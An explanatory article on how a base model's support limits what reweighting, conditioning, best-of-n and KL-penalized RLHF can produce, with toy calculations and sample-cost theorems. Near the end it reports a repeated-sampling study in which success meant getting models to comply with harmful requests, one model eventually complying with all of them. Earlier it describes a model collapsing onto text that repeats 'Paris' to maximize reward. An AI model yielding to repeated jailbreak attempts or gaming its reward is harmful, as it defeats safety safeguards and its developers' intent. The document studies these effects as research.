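# Base-model support as a ceiling on what reweighting and conditioning can produce

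## What does it mean to reweight or condition a fixed language model?

The support of a language model is the set of outputs to which the model gives more than zero probability. Many alignment methods (methods for making a model behave as people want) leave the model's weights, its learned numbers, unchanged and change only which outputs reach the user. For example, a developer can draw twenty answers and return the one that scores best, or discard every answer that a filter flags. These methods can only select from outputs the model can already produce, so its support is a ceiling on what they can return. An output within the support can still be so improbable that nobody will ever see it. These limits apply to both harmful and helpful outputs, so the ceiling interests people in AI safety as both an obstacle and a possible protection.

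### From next tokens to whole outputs

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and everything written so far, it gives a probability to each possible next token, including a special token that ends the output. The probability of a whole output y is the product of these:

p(y) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · … · p(end | y)

Suppose a model gives the first token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.2, then stops with probability 0.9. The whole answer has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. The probability of a longer output is the product of more such factors, so it becomes tiny even for ordinary text. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) gives a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹³ for the sentence "There is always a chance". The behavior probability p(S) is therefore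 usually more useful than the probability of a single string. It is the total probability of all outputs that show some behavior S, such as being polite, and it can be large even if each of those outputs is very unlikely, because there are so many of them. All these probabilities depend on the prompt, but the formulas below omit it because it stays fixed.

The base model is the fixed model p from which a method starts. It is usually a pretrained model, one that has learned only to predict text, though "pretrained" now covers several stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family, describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" that strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, then an extension to longer inputs. Post-training, which turns the model into an assistant, comes after these stages. Before post-training, a model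 continues text more than it answers questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, stops after two sentences about Bush.

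Sometimes p is a checkpoint from after pretraining. In the experiments of *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), reinforcement learning starts from a model that has already learned to imitate example answers. Several lines of post-training can also start from one pretrained model, as in *Represented but misread* (2026), which follows three separate lines from the same OLMo 3 7B base. A ceiling therefore has to be stated for a particular checkpoint, because an answer that the pretrained model almost never gives may be routine for a checkpoint two stages later.

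### Weights, conditioning and tilting

To reweight a model, choose a weight w(y) for every output, zero or positive, multiply the model's probability by it, and renormalize:

q(y) = p(y) w(y) / Z,  where Z = Σ p(y) w(y)

The sum runs over all outputs, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The density ratio q(y)/p(y), which equals w(y)/Z, is the factor by which reweighting multiplies an output's probability. Two outputs with the same weight keep their relative odds, regardless of how the other outputs are weighted.

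Conditioning is the case where w is 1 for outputs that show a chosen behavior S and 0 for all others. Then Z is p(S), and each output that shows S has probability p(y)/p(S). Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, use the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Strings with a curse get probability zero, and the rest keep their relative probabilities. In Bayesian terms, p is the prior belief about what the text will be, "it contains no curse" is the evidence, and the resulting distribution q is the posterior, or updated belief. Conditioning can also use soft evidence, such as a classifier's probability that each string is inoffensive. That probability can serve as w(y), and Z becomes the overall probability that a string from p is inoffensive.

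A reward tilt uses w(y) = exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is a score for the output and β is a positive number called the temperature. A high β shrinks the differences in score, which keeps q close to p, and a low β amplifies them. If β = 1 and the reward is the log of the classifier's probability, the tilt is the soft posterior just described. If the reward is 1 inside S and 0 outside it, the tilt approaches conditioning on S as β approaches zero, provided that p(S) is above zero.

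Suppose a model has only four outputs, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 and 0. C earns a reward of 1, while A and B earn nothing. At β = 0.2, C's weight is e⁵, about 148, and Z is 0.90 + 0.09 + 1.48 = 2.47.

| Output | Base model p | Reward | Conditioned on "not A" | Reward tilt, β = 0.2 | Density ratio of the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.364 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.09 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.036 | 0.40 |
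| C | 0.01 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.600 | 60 |
| D | 0 | any finite value | 0 | 0 | undefined |

C's probability rises from 1% to 60%. The probabilities of A and B fall by the same factor, so A is still ten times as likely as B. D stays at zero whatever its reward, because any finite weight times zero is zero. Conditioning on D alone doesn't define a distribution, since Z would be zero. Whether a real model ever gives an output a probability of exactly zero is a separate question.

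The shift can look sudden to an observer who sees only the most common answer, even though the probabilities change smoothly with β. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) write the log-odds between two outputs after a tilt as their old log-odds plus their difference in reward divided by β. C starts with odds of 1 to 90 against A, so it overtakes A once 1/β exceeds log 90, about 4.5. A still leads 0.59 to 0.36 at β = 0.25, but C leads at β = 0.2.

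### Why reinforcement learning with a KL penalty belongs here

Reinforcement learning from human feedback does change a model's weights, so at first sight it has no place among methods that reweight a fixed model. It belongs because of a term in its objective, the KL divergence. The KL divergence from q to p is the average, over outputs drawn from q, of the log of the density ratio:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log( q(y)/p(y) )

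The divergence of q from p is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. For the tilt in the table it is about 2.09 (with natural logarithms), and for conditioning on C it is log 100, or about 4.61. It is infinite if any output with positive probability under q has zero probability under p.

The standard objective is the average reward minus β times this divergence from the base model:

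J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β KL(q‖p)

Korbak and colleagues showed that the best possible q is a reward tilt, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a short version of the proof. Write q* for the tilt p(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Taking logs and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(q*(y)/p(y)) + β log Z. Substitute this for r(y) in J, and the terms in log p cancel:

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q‖q*)

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive and is zero only when q equals q*, so the tilt q* is the unique optimum. In the toy case, the tilt scores 0.18 and the untouched base model scores 0.01. Conditioning on C gives the full reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.92, for a score of 0.08.

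The penalty ties the optimum to p. Without it, J is just the average reward, which is highest when all the probability is on the best-scoring output. If D had a reward of 2, the unpenalized optimum would always produce D. Korbak and colleagues call this kind of concentration distribution collapse, and it also happens in practice. *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a forum version of their argument, includes samples from a model trained with a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". One mention was enough to earn the full reward, but the model converged on a narrow set of texts that repeat the word as often as possible.

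One commenter on the forum post did not regard collapse as a fault, arguing that the best output is usually what one wants and that the reward should include diversity if it matters. Another replied that staying close to existing text guards against optimizing bad feedback. They seem to disagree about how far the reward can be trusted. Even if it can be, dropping the penalty removes the guarantee that the optimum is a reweighting of p.

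The proof concerns the optimum of an objective. A trained network may not reach that optimum, so it is at best an approximate tilt. Korbak and colleagues point out that the network may be unable to represent q*, so training approximates it with the nearest distribution it can find. Training methods also differ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that PPO samples answers and updates the model on their penalized rewards, whereas DPO uses the formula for the optimum to train directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early at a chosen KL threshold.

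### Drawing from the reweighted distribution

Rejection sampling draws from the posterior without any training. To condition p on a behavior, the sampler draws an output from p, returns it if it shows the behavior, and otherwise discards it and draws again. This gives the posterior exactly, because the chance that y is the first output to pass is p(y) on the first draw, p(y)(1 − p(S)) on the second, and so on, and these terms add up to p(y)/p(S).

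For other weights, rejection sampling requires a number M that is at least as large as every density ratio q(y)/p(y), and it accepts each draw with probability q(y)/(M p(y)). In the toy case, M is 60. The sampler accepts every C and about 0.7% of the As and Bs, and the accepted outputs follow the tilted distribution exactly. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* warns that many papers on language models use "rejection sampling" to mean a different procedure, best-of-n.

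Best-of-n draws n outputs from the base model and returns the one with the highest score. Nobody picks a weight function in advance here, but the result is still a reweighting. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive its exact distribution for the case where no two outputs have the same score. Let F(y) be the base model's probability of drawing something that scores no better than y, and F⁻(y) its probability of drawing something strictly worse. The winner scores no better than y exactly when all n draws do, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. Subtract the chance that all n are strictly worse, and what remains is the probability of returning y:

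F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

This expression depends only on p, n and the ranking of the outputs, so the size of the rewards has no effect, unlike in a tilt. The density ratio is at most n, because y can only be selected if it appears among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most n·p(y), which is zero for D.

In the toy case, best-of-n returns C whenever C appears at least once, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10% for n = 10 and 60% for n = 91, where it matches the tilt at β = 0.2. With only two reward levels and ties broken at random, the probabilities of A and B match too. In general, the two methods differ. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that for one-step outputs with distinct rewards, they coincide only when the rewards follow one particular exponential curve. It also proves that as outputs get longer,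 the per-token divergence between the methods shrinks to zero if n grows exponentially with length and the reward is a sum of local scores. Real reward models typically judge an answer as a whole, so this result gives reason to expect only a loose similarity between the two methods in practice.

Beirami and colleagues also showed that log n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers gave as the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model, is only an upper bound. In the toy case, the true divergence can never exceed log 100, however many samples one draws, while the formula grows without limit.

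### The target and the sampler

Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from sampling from it. The same tilt can be the target of a training run or of a rejection sampler, and either step can go wrong while the other goes well. Even a perfect sampler will produce the wrong outputs if the reward fails to capture what people want, and a good target may still be too hard to sample from. Methods more sophisticated than rejection sampling usually can't sample exactly, because Z is a sum over every possible string. Rejection sampling can be impractically slow. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* calculates an acceptance rate of about 0.00004 for a modest-looking tilt, with β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 1 between the average output and the best one.

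A sampler can also add zeros that the target doesn't have. Most samplers draw candidates from a proposal distribution and then correct with weights. Xefteri and colleagues note that if the proposal never produces a string the target allows, that string gets a false zero that drawing more samples won't fix. Suppose the four toy outputs are single tokens, and a decoder drops the least likely 1% of options before it draws. C then never appears, although the target gives it 0.60. D is also missing, and the samples alone don't show that the causes differ. Restoring the dropped options brings back C but not D, because D is missing from the target itself and no sampler faithful to the target will ever return it.

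## Can reweighting ever produce what the base model gives no probability?

Reweighting cannot produce an output to which the base model gives zero probability. In q(y) = p(y)w(y)/Z, a probability of zero stays zero under any finite weight, as it did for D in the toy case. The support of q is therefore the set of outputs for which p(y) and w(y) are both positive, which can be smaller than the support of p but never larger.

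Repeating the procedure doesn't help. Suppose a first round uses the weights w₁, and a second round reweights the result with w₂:

q₁(y) = p(y) w₁(y) / Z₁

q₂(y) = q₁(y) w₂(y) / Z₂ = p(y) w₁(y) w₂(y) / (Z₁Z₂)

Reweighting p by w₁ and then by w₂ is the same as reweighting it once by w₁w₂. A third round multiplies in w₃, and so on for any number of rounds. This holds even if someone chooses the later weights after seeing the earlier results, because the product of finite numbers is still finite.

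*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) evaluates ProRL, a training recipe that periodically resets the reference model in its KL penalty. If each round reached its optimum and the next round used that optimum as its reference, k rounds with the same reward and β would equal one tilt of the original model at β/k. In the toy case, two rounds at β = 0.2 would raise C from 1% to 99.6%, but D would stay at zero.

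Conversely, reweighting p can produce any distribution q whose support lies inside that of p, by using the weights w(y) = q(y)/p(y) wherever p(y) is positive. So if the weights can be chosen freely, exact zeros in p are the only limit on what reweighting can produce. The proof assumes that every returned output comes from the model and that the prompt stays fixed. A filter that replaces a flagged answer with a stock refusal breaks the first assumption because it adds its own text, and a new prompt breaks the second because it changes p.

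### The softmax objection

Language models almost never give a permitted output a probability of exactly zero. The last step of a typical model is a softmax, which turns a score zᵢ for each token (its logit) into a probability:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token gets some probability at every step. The probability of a finite output is the product of finitely many of these positive probabilities, so it is also positive.

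An untrained model that gives equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens assigns any particular 100-token text a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. This is positive, so the model has the same support as the best trained model with the same vocabulary. By the converse above, some set of finite weights turns the untrained model into the trained one, though those weights would have to contain everything the trained model has learned.

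The strict claim is therefore true but excludes almost nothing. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, concludes that literal support is usually the wrong distinction to draw, and Li and Liu call it too weak for analyzing what a model can do. Li and Liu describe imitating example answers as reweighting the base model by the ratio of the examples' probability to the base model's. This ratio becomes infinite where the base model gives zero, which they treat as the boundary between bringing out an ability and creating one. A softmax never gives exactly zero, so the ratio can become enormous but not infinite, and exact zeros can't mark that boundary in practice.

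### Support is not a list of the training data

A model's support includes sequences that were not in its training data. Most long sentences that a model generates are new, and the softmax gives positive probability even to sequences that could never occur in training.

In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) study token sequences that can't appear in training data. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, always cuts the same text in the same way. GPT-2's tokenizer turns "the" into one token. The tokens "th" and "e" also spell "the", but the tokenizer never produces that pair for this word, so no training corpus, however large, will encode the word that way. Even "Hello, world" has hundreds of these alternative encodings, and the model gives all of them some probability.

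Other kinds of model do give zero probability to outcomes that don't appear in their data. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a model that estimates the probability of a two-outcome event, such as a biased coin landing heads, by its frequency in the data. If heads has a true probability of 1%, a sample of 100 tosses contains no heads about 37% of the time. The estimate is then exactly zero, although heads is possible. A softmax with finite logits can't make this mistake because it always gives a positive probability, but for the same reason, a positive probability doesn't show that the model has learned anything about the event.

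The size of the probability is the useful information, and it depends heavily on the training data. Chen and colleagues see little hope that next-token prediction will prepare a model for a task unless the distribution behind the training data already gives good responses reasonable probability. A particular answer can meet this condition without appearing in the corpus, because the condition applies to the underlying distribution.

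### Where exact zeros come from

Token probabilities of exactly zero occur in deployed systems mostly because of the decoder, the procedure that draws tokens from the model's probabilities. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens at each step and sets the probability of the rest to zero. Top-p truncation does the same but keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold.

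Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04. Top-p with a threshold of 0.95 keeps the first three and drops the fourth. Many decoders first apply a sampling temperature T (unrelated to the β of a reward tilt), which raises each probability to the power 1/T and renormalizes. With T = 0.6, the probabilities become roughly 0.870, 0.108, 0.015 and 0.007. The first two now add up to more than 0.95, so the decoder drops the other two. Wu and colleagues used this temperature and threshold in their evaluations. Truncation applies at every step, so a long output has zero probability if even one of its tokens is dropped.

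Grammar masks block every token that would break a required format, such as valid code. They generally give a different distribution from conditioning on the format, although they are often described as doing the same thing. Suppose a model opens with "a" or "b" equally often, and the rest of the output fits the grammar 90% of the time after "a" and 10% of the time after "b". Conditioning on grammatical outputs makes 90% of them start with "a". A mask leaves the openings at 50% each, because it forces the output to continue grammatically after either one. Vieira and colleagues call this change in relative probabilities warping. They prove that a masked output's probability is its original probability divided by the product of the shares of probability the mask kept at each step. Masking is therefore still a reweighting, so the proof for exact support covers it, and the same algebra covers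 truncation.

Masks can also block outputs by mistake. Vieira and colleagues built a mask that permits only the tokenizer's own encodings, using a fast test on neighboring pairs of tokens. The test rejected some legitimate pairs because real tokenizers split text into chunks before they merge characters into tokens. For example, two newline tokens in a row are legitimate in some contexts but not in others. They had to add a list of exceptions.

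A length limit gives zero probability to every output that would exceed it. Wu and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens per response. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, their 1.5-billion-parameter base model used 16,363 tokens on average, and the same model after ProRL training used 7,786. A much tighter limit would probably cut off more of the base model's answers than the trained model's, and so understate the base model's abilities.

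Rounding is the remaining source of zero probabilities. In 32-bit arithmetic, the exponential of anything below about −104 rounds to zero, so a token whose logit is further than that below the highest logit gets no probability. Samplers can exclude tokens with much smaller gaps. JAX, a numerical library for running neural networks, adds random noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. Because the noise is generated from a finite number of random bits, it has a maximum, so a token whose logit is far enough below the highest can never be picked. According to the library's documentation, default sampling in 32-bit arithmetic is biased for events with probability below about 10⁻⁷. A more precise mode lowers this limit to about 10⁻¹⁴ and roughly doubles the computation needed for sampling.

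Most of these zeros disappear if the operator changes a setting. Someone using the model through a service with fixed settings can't do that, so their base model is in effect the model together with its decoder. Anyone making a claim about exact support has to specify whether it includes the decoder.

### Single outputs and behaviors

A behavior can be common even when each output that shows it is extremely rare. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, writes ordinary English all the time. Vieira and colleagues measured how improbable ordinary English is under several models. For Llama 3.1 8B, strings from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, averaged 161.5 bits each, where each bit halves the probability. This corresponds to a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁹ for a string of about 22 words.

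Long mathematical answers are a more extreme case. The base model that Wu and colleagues used for ProRL got 85% of its attempts right on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with answers averaging 5,700 tokens. Its average entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next token is, was 0.42 nats per token. Over 5,700 tokens, that gives a typical answer a probability of around 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. This estimate is rough, and low-temperature sampling makes the answers likelier than this. Still, any single answer is extremely unlikely, even though the model has a 0.85 probability of answering correctly.

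The same thing happens with sequences that never occur in training. When Vieira and colleagues conditioned Llama 3.1 8B on using only the tokenizer's own encodings, the measured improvement was about 1.4 bits per string. By their theorem, the improvement equals −log₂ of the probability that the unconditioned model uses only those encodings, so that probability is about 2⁻¹·⁴, or 0.38. Roughly 62% of the texts the model generates therefore contain at least one encoding that could not have appeared in the training data. The chance of generating one at any given token is small, but it adds up over a long text.

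How broadly one defines a behavior matters a lot. "Proves the theorem" may be common while "proves the theorem without algebra" is very rare, and selecting for the first does not favor the second over other proofs. Wu and colleagues prove this for ideal tilts with rewards that depend only on whether an answer is right or wrong.

### Accessible support

The usual repair is to replace "has positive probability" with "turns up often enough to find". In the 2026 revision of their paper, Wu and colleagues define this for questions that have a checkable answer. Let s(x) be the probability that one response to question x passes the checker, with the decoder's temperature and truncation included. For a threshold ε above zero, the accessible set is

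A_ε = { x : s(x) > ε }

Because s(x) adds up all the correct responses, it is the probability of a behavior. The choice of ε is up to the evaluator.

Nobody can observe s(x) directly, so Wu and colleagues sample n responses and record whether at least one passes. A question with s(x) = 0.0001 passes this test about 56% of the time at n = 8,192, so two runs of the same evaluation can easily disagree about it. If all 8,192 independent draws fail, s(x) could still be above zero, with a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.00037.

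Whether a base model appears able to solve a puzzle depends on the checker as well as the number of samples. Wu and colleagues found that the base model often gave usable answers to Reasoning Gym puzzles in a form the checker rejected. For example, it put spaces between the letters of a palindrome ("k h g a g h k") or wrote "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" when the checker accepted only the factors. They clarified the prompts and made the checker more tolerant because some formatting errors would otherwise have counted as failures to solve the puzzle.

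A checker can also give credit for lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing has a more than 99.9% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 8,192 attempts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that checking only the final answer can credit faulty reasoning, and that rare false passes can affect results when there are many samples.

Li and Liu use the term accessible support more loosely, for the behaviors that a model can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, decoding, search, optimization and divergence from the base model. They call it a diagnostic concept and don't offer a unique way to estimate it. Their definition can cover a long task that a search procedure completes but plain sampling never does. Wu and colleagues' definition can include such a task only if the search counts as part of the decoder. Li and Liu's concept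 is hard to refute, however, because unless the budgets are fixed beforehand, any surprising success can be explained by saying that the behavior was accessible on a larger budget.

Chen and colleagues avoid drawing a line between accessible and inaccessible. For a target distribution q and a number of samples N, their coverage profile is

Cov_N(q‖p) = the probability, for y drawn from q, that q(y)/p(y) ≥ N

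The coverage profile measures how much of the target's probability lies on outputs that p makes at least N times too rare. For the toy tilt at β = 0.2, it is 0.60 for N up to about 60, because C has a density ratio of 60, and zero for larger N. The profile stays finite even when the model gives an output zero probability. In the coin example, the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model trained on data with no heads is infinite, while the coverage profile is only 0.01, the share of cases that the model misses. But computing the profile requires the target's probabilities, which nobody knows for human-written text.

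With any of these repairs, the claim "the model cannot do this" has to be narrowed to "the model cannot do this within this budget, with this decoder and this checker". For one of Wu and colleagues' hard mathematics problems, the full claim would be that none of 8,192 responses, sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 with a limit of 32,768 tokens, passed the benchmark's checker. A different decoder or a more tolerant checker could reverse this result even with the same model weights.

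Part of the theorem no longer holds when accessible support replaces exact support, because reweighting can enlarge accessible support but not exact support. Suppose the correct answers to a question have a total probability of 0.0001 and the accessibility threshold ε is 0.001. A tilt that gives correct answers a weight of 100 and all others a weight of 1 raises the total to about 0.01, which makes the question accessible. Wu and colleagues prove that an ideal tilt of this kind never removes a question from the accessible set and may add some.

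Reweighting can still increase a behavior's probability only by a limited factor. If no output has a density ratio above M, no behavior can become more than M times as probable. For best-of-n, M is at most n, so raising a behavior's probability from 10⁻⁴⁹ to the same threshold of 0.001 would take at least 10⁴⁶ draws.

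## How many samples does a rare behavior cost?

Best-of-n can multiply a behavior's probability by at most n, so producing a rare behavior takes many samples. Seeing the behavior once takes few samples compared with measuring how often it occurs, and imitating a whole target distribution can take far more than either.

### Waiting for one hit

Write p for the behavior probability p(S), and suppose that the draws are independent. All k of them miss S with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one hit is

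1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

When S is "the answer is correct", this probability is pass@k, which researchers also use to compare trained models with their base models. For small p and few draws, the probability is close to kp. For example, a thousand draws will include a one-in-a-million behavior about 0.1% of the time.

The first hit takes an average of T = 1/p draws. The first draw always counts as one, and with probability 1 − p it misses and the wait starts again, so T = 1 + (1 − p)T, which gives T = 1/p.

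A hit takes 1/p draws on average, but that is too few to rely on, because 1/p draws produce a hit only about 63% of the time. For a 95% chance, (1 − p)ᵏ has to fall to 0.05, so k = log 20 / (−log(1 − p)). The natural log of 20 is almost exactly 3, and −log(1 − p) is close to p when p is small, so k is about 3/p. Output C in the toy case, with a probability of 0.01, takes 100 draws on average and 299 for a 95% chance. Another 3/p draws cut the remaining chance of failure by a factor of 20.

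The formula accounts for producing a hit but not for recognizing one. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, found that without an automatic check, selecting answers by majority vote or reward model stops improving after several hundred samples. Beyond that point, the model may keep producing correct answers that these methods fail to select.

### What zero hits shows

The same formula limits what a test with no hits can establish. If a behavior has probability p per draw, the chance that n draws all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−np) for small p. That chance is about 5% at np = 3 and smaller for larger p, so zero hits rule out any p above about 3/n at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the bound of 0.00037 for 8,192 failed attempts came from it.

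A developer who reads 1,000 outputs and finds no curse has shown only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 contain one. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a test of this size would still find none 37% of the time. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean outputs.

The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound. It is not the probability that p lies below 3/n, which depends on prior beliefs about p. A uniform prior from 0 to 1 would give nearly the same number as a posterior probability, but it is a strange choice for a behavior everyone expects to be rare, since it puts 99% of the probability on values above 0.01.

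Measuring p takes more draws than finding one hit. The number of hits in n draws averages np and varies by about √(np), so the relative error is roughly 1/√(np). An estimate good to 10% needs about 100 hits, which takes about 100/p draws. In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) prove that as p shrinks toward zero, the estimate stays accurate relative to p exactly when np grows without bound. If np instead settles at a constant c, the estimate is zero with probability e⁻ᶜ, even as n grows.

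### How length multiplies the price

Requirements that apply to every token become expensive quickly. Suppose that at each step, given that the output has met the requirement so far, 90% of the next-token probability goes to tokens that still meet it. Over 200 tokens the behavior probability is

0.9²⁰⁰ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

If a requirement keeps 90% of the probability at each token, getting one 200-token output that meets it takes about 1.4 billion draws on average, and 4.2 billion for a 95% chance. For a 400-token output, the probability of meeting it is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. These figures are very sensitive to the rate per token. If the requirement keeps 99% at each token, a 200-token output meets it 13% of the time, so one success takes seven or eight draws on average.

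Long outputs don't always require many samples, because these rates depend on the text so far and a model tends to continue as it began. Suppose a model opens in French 1% of the time and, once it has, each further token stays in French with probability 0.999. A 200-token French answer then has a behavior probability of about 0.008, or one in 120. The first token accounts for nearly all of that rarity. With the 90% requirement, each token lowers the probability by the same factor, so methods that check partial outputs, such as sequential Monte Carlo, have many chances to intervene.

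### Why benchmarks follow a different curve

The chance of failing a single problem shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but the failure rate across a whole benchmark falls much more slowly. *Large Language Monkeys* tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues with automatic tests. The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. If every issue had had a success probability of 0.159, 20 attempts each would have solved 97% of them, so the issues must differ widely in difficulty.

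Across several tasks and models, the share of problems solved often followed the curve

average pass@k ≈ exp(−a·k⁻ᵇ)

for constants a and b that depend on the model and the benchmark. Once most problems are solved, the share still unsolved is about a·k⁻ᵇ, which is a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, asked how exponentials on single problems could add up to this. They plotted each problem separately for the Pythia models, a family of small open models, on 128 mathematics problems, and for several commercial and open models on 159 harmful requests, where a "success" was getting the model to comply. Every individual curve was exponential, as the formula requires.

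The power law comes from the spread of p across problems. In the simplest case, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the unsolved share after k draws is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ over that range, which is 1/(k + 1). Nine draws leave 10% of the problems unsolved, 99 leave 1%, and 999 leave 0.1%. After k draws, almost all problems with p well above 1/k have been solved and most of the rest have p below about 1/k, so the curve over k reflects how many problems have p close to zero.

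In general, suppose the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like c·pᵇ⁻¹. Since (1 − p)ᵏ is close to exp(−kp) for small p, the unsolved share is

∫ c·pᵇ⁻¹ exp(−kp) dp = c·Γ(b)·k⁻ᵇ

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant here once b is fixed. Schaeffer and colleagues prove this and, under mild conditions, its converse: a power law in k implies this kind of pile-up near zero. The exponent matters a great deal to anyone paying for the samples. With b = 1, halving the failures takes twice as many draws, and with b = 0.3 it takes ten times as many.

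One of their models, Llama 3 8B Instruct, did not follow this pattern. It complied with every harmful request within the sampling budget, so it had no group of requests with near-zero success rates, and its average success rate rose faster than any power law.

This makes it hard to say how many samples a benchmark needs. In the equal-spread example the model succeeds on half of its attempts, yet the average of 1/p across problems is infinite because a few problems with p near zero dominate it. Forecasts for larger numbers of samples have a related weakness. They depend on problems whose p is well below one over the number of samples already drawn, which is too small to measure. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the distribution of p, using the count of problems with no successes to estimate its lower end. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this gave about a tenth of the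 error of fitting the power law directly. For real problems the forecast still depends on the assumed shape of the distribution near zero. If 5% of the problems were impossible for the model, the fraction solved would eventually level off at 95%, and the samples drawn before then might not reveal this.

### Reaching a distribution at a given distance

A reweighting method usually aims at a whole distribution, and KL divergence measures how far that distribution lies from the base model. For best-of-n, the distance has a simple formula when ties are negligible. Give each output its percentile u in the base model's ranking by score, so that a random draw has u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws then has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also its density ratio to the base model. Averaging the log of this ratio gives

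KL = ∫ n·uⁿ⁻¹ log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression is an upper bound in general. They also showed that if no output has a probability above δ, the true divergence falls short of the formula by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For long texts, where single outputs have probabilities like 10⁻⁴⁹, that gap is negligible for any practical n. It can be large when single outputs are likely, as in the toy case.

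Solving the bound for n gives the number of draws needed to reach a distance D. For large n, (n − 1)/n is nearly 1, so log n must be at least about D + 1, and n at least about exp(D + 1). Reaching a distance of 5 takes around 400 draws, 10 takes around 60,000, and 20 takes around 1.3 billion.

For any rule that returns one of n independent draws, including best-of-n, the density ratio is at most n, so the KL divergence can't exceed log n. Wahi cautions against reading this as a fixed ceiling, since log n keeps growing with n. But raising the limit by one nat takes e (about 2.7) times as many samples.

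Beating the base model's typical output takes far fewer samples than moving a long way from it. Beirami and colleagues show that a best-of-n output beats a fresh draw with probability at most n/(n + 1). All n + 1 draws are equally likely to be the best, so the fresh one wins 1 time in n + 1. Nineteen draws can therefore reach a 95% win rate, at a KL divergence of about 2 nats from the base model.

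### The exp(KL) theorem

Importance sampling uses draws from p to estimate averages under a target q. It weights each draw by its density ratio q(y)/p(y), so outputs that are rarer under p than under q count for more. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that about exp(KL(q‖p)) draws are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate in a fairly general setting.

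Write L for KL(q‖p), and let Y be an output drawn from q. The log of Y's density ratio averages L but varies from one output to another. The theorem has two halves:

- If n = exp(L + t), the average error is at most e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log ratio > L + t/2), for a quantity whose root mean square under q is 1.
- If n = exp(L − t), the average weight of the draws is at least 1 − δ with probability no more than e^(−t/2) + P(log ratio ≤ L − t/2)/(1 − δ).

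The average weight is a good test because its expected value is exactly 1 for any q. With too few samples, the average is usually near zero because the outputs that contribute nearly all of the expected value haven't been sampled yet.

The second half has a short proof. Most of q's probability lies on outputs whose log ratio is above L − t/2. Each of these is more than exp(L − t/2) times less likely under p than under q, so their total probability under p is at most exp(−L + t/2). The chance that exp(L − t) draws from p include one of them is therefore at most exp(L − t) · exp(−L + t/2) = e^(−t/2). If the sample has none, only the remaining outputs contribute to the average weight, and their expected contribution is the small probability that q gives them. This gives the last term of the bound. The argument doesn't depend on using the weights to choose an output, so it also applies to someone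 who wants to return a typical output of q. With far fewer than exp(L) draws, the sample probably doesn't contain one.

Conditioning on a behavior S is a simple case because every output that shows S has the same density ratio, 1/p(S). L is therefore log(1/p(S)), and exp(L) is 1/p(S), the average number of samples needed to get one that shows S. The theorem extends this sample count to targets whose density ratios vary.

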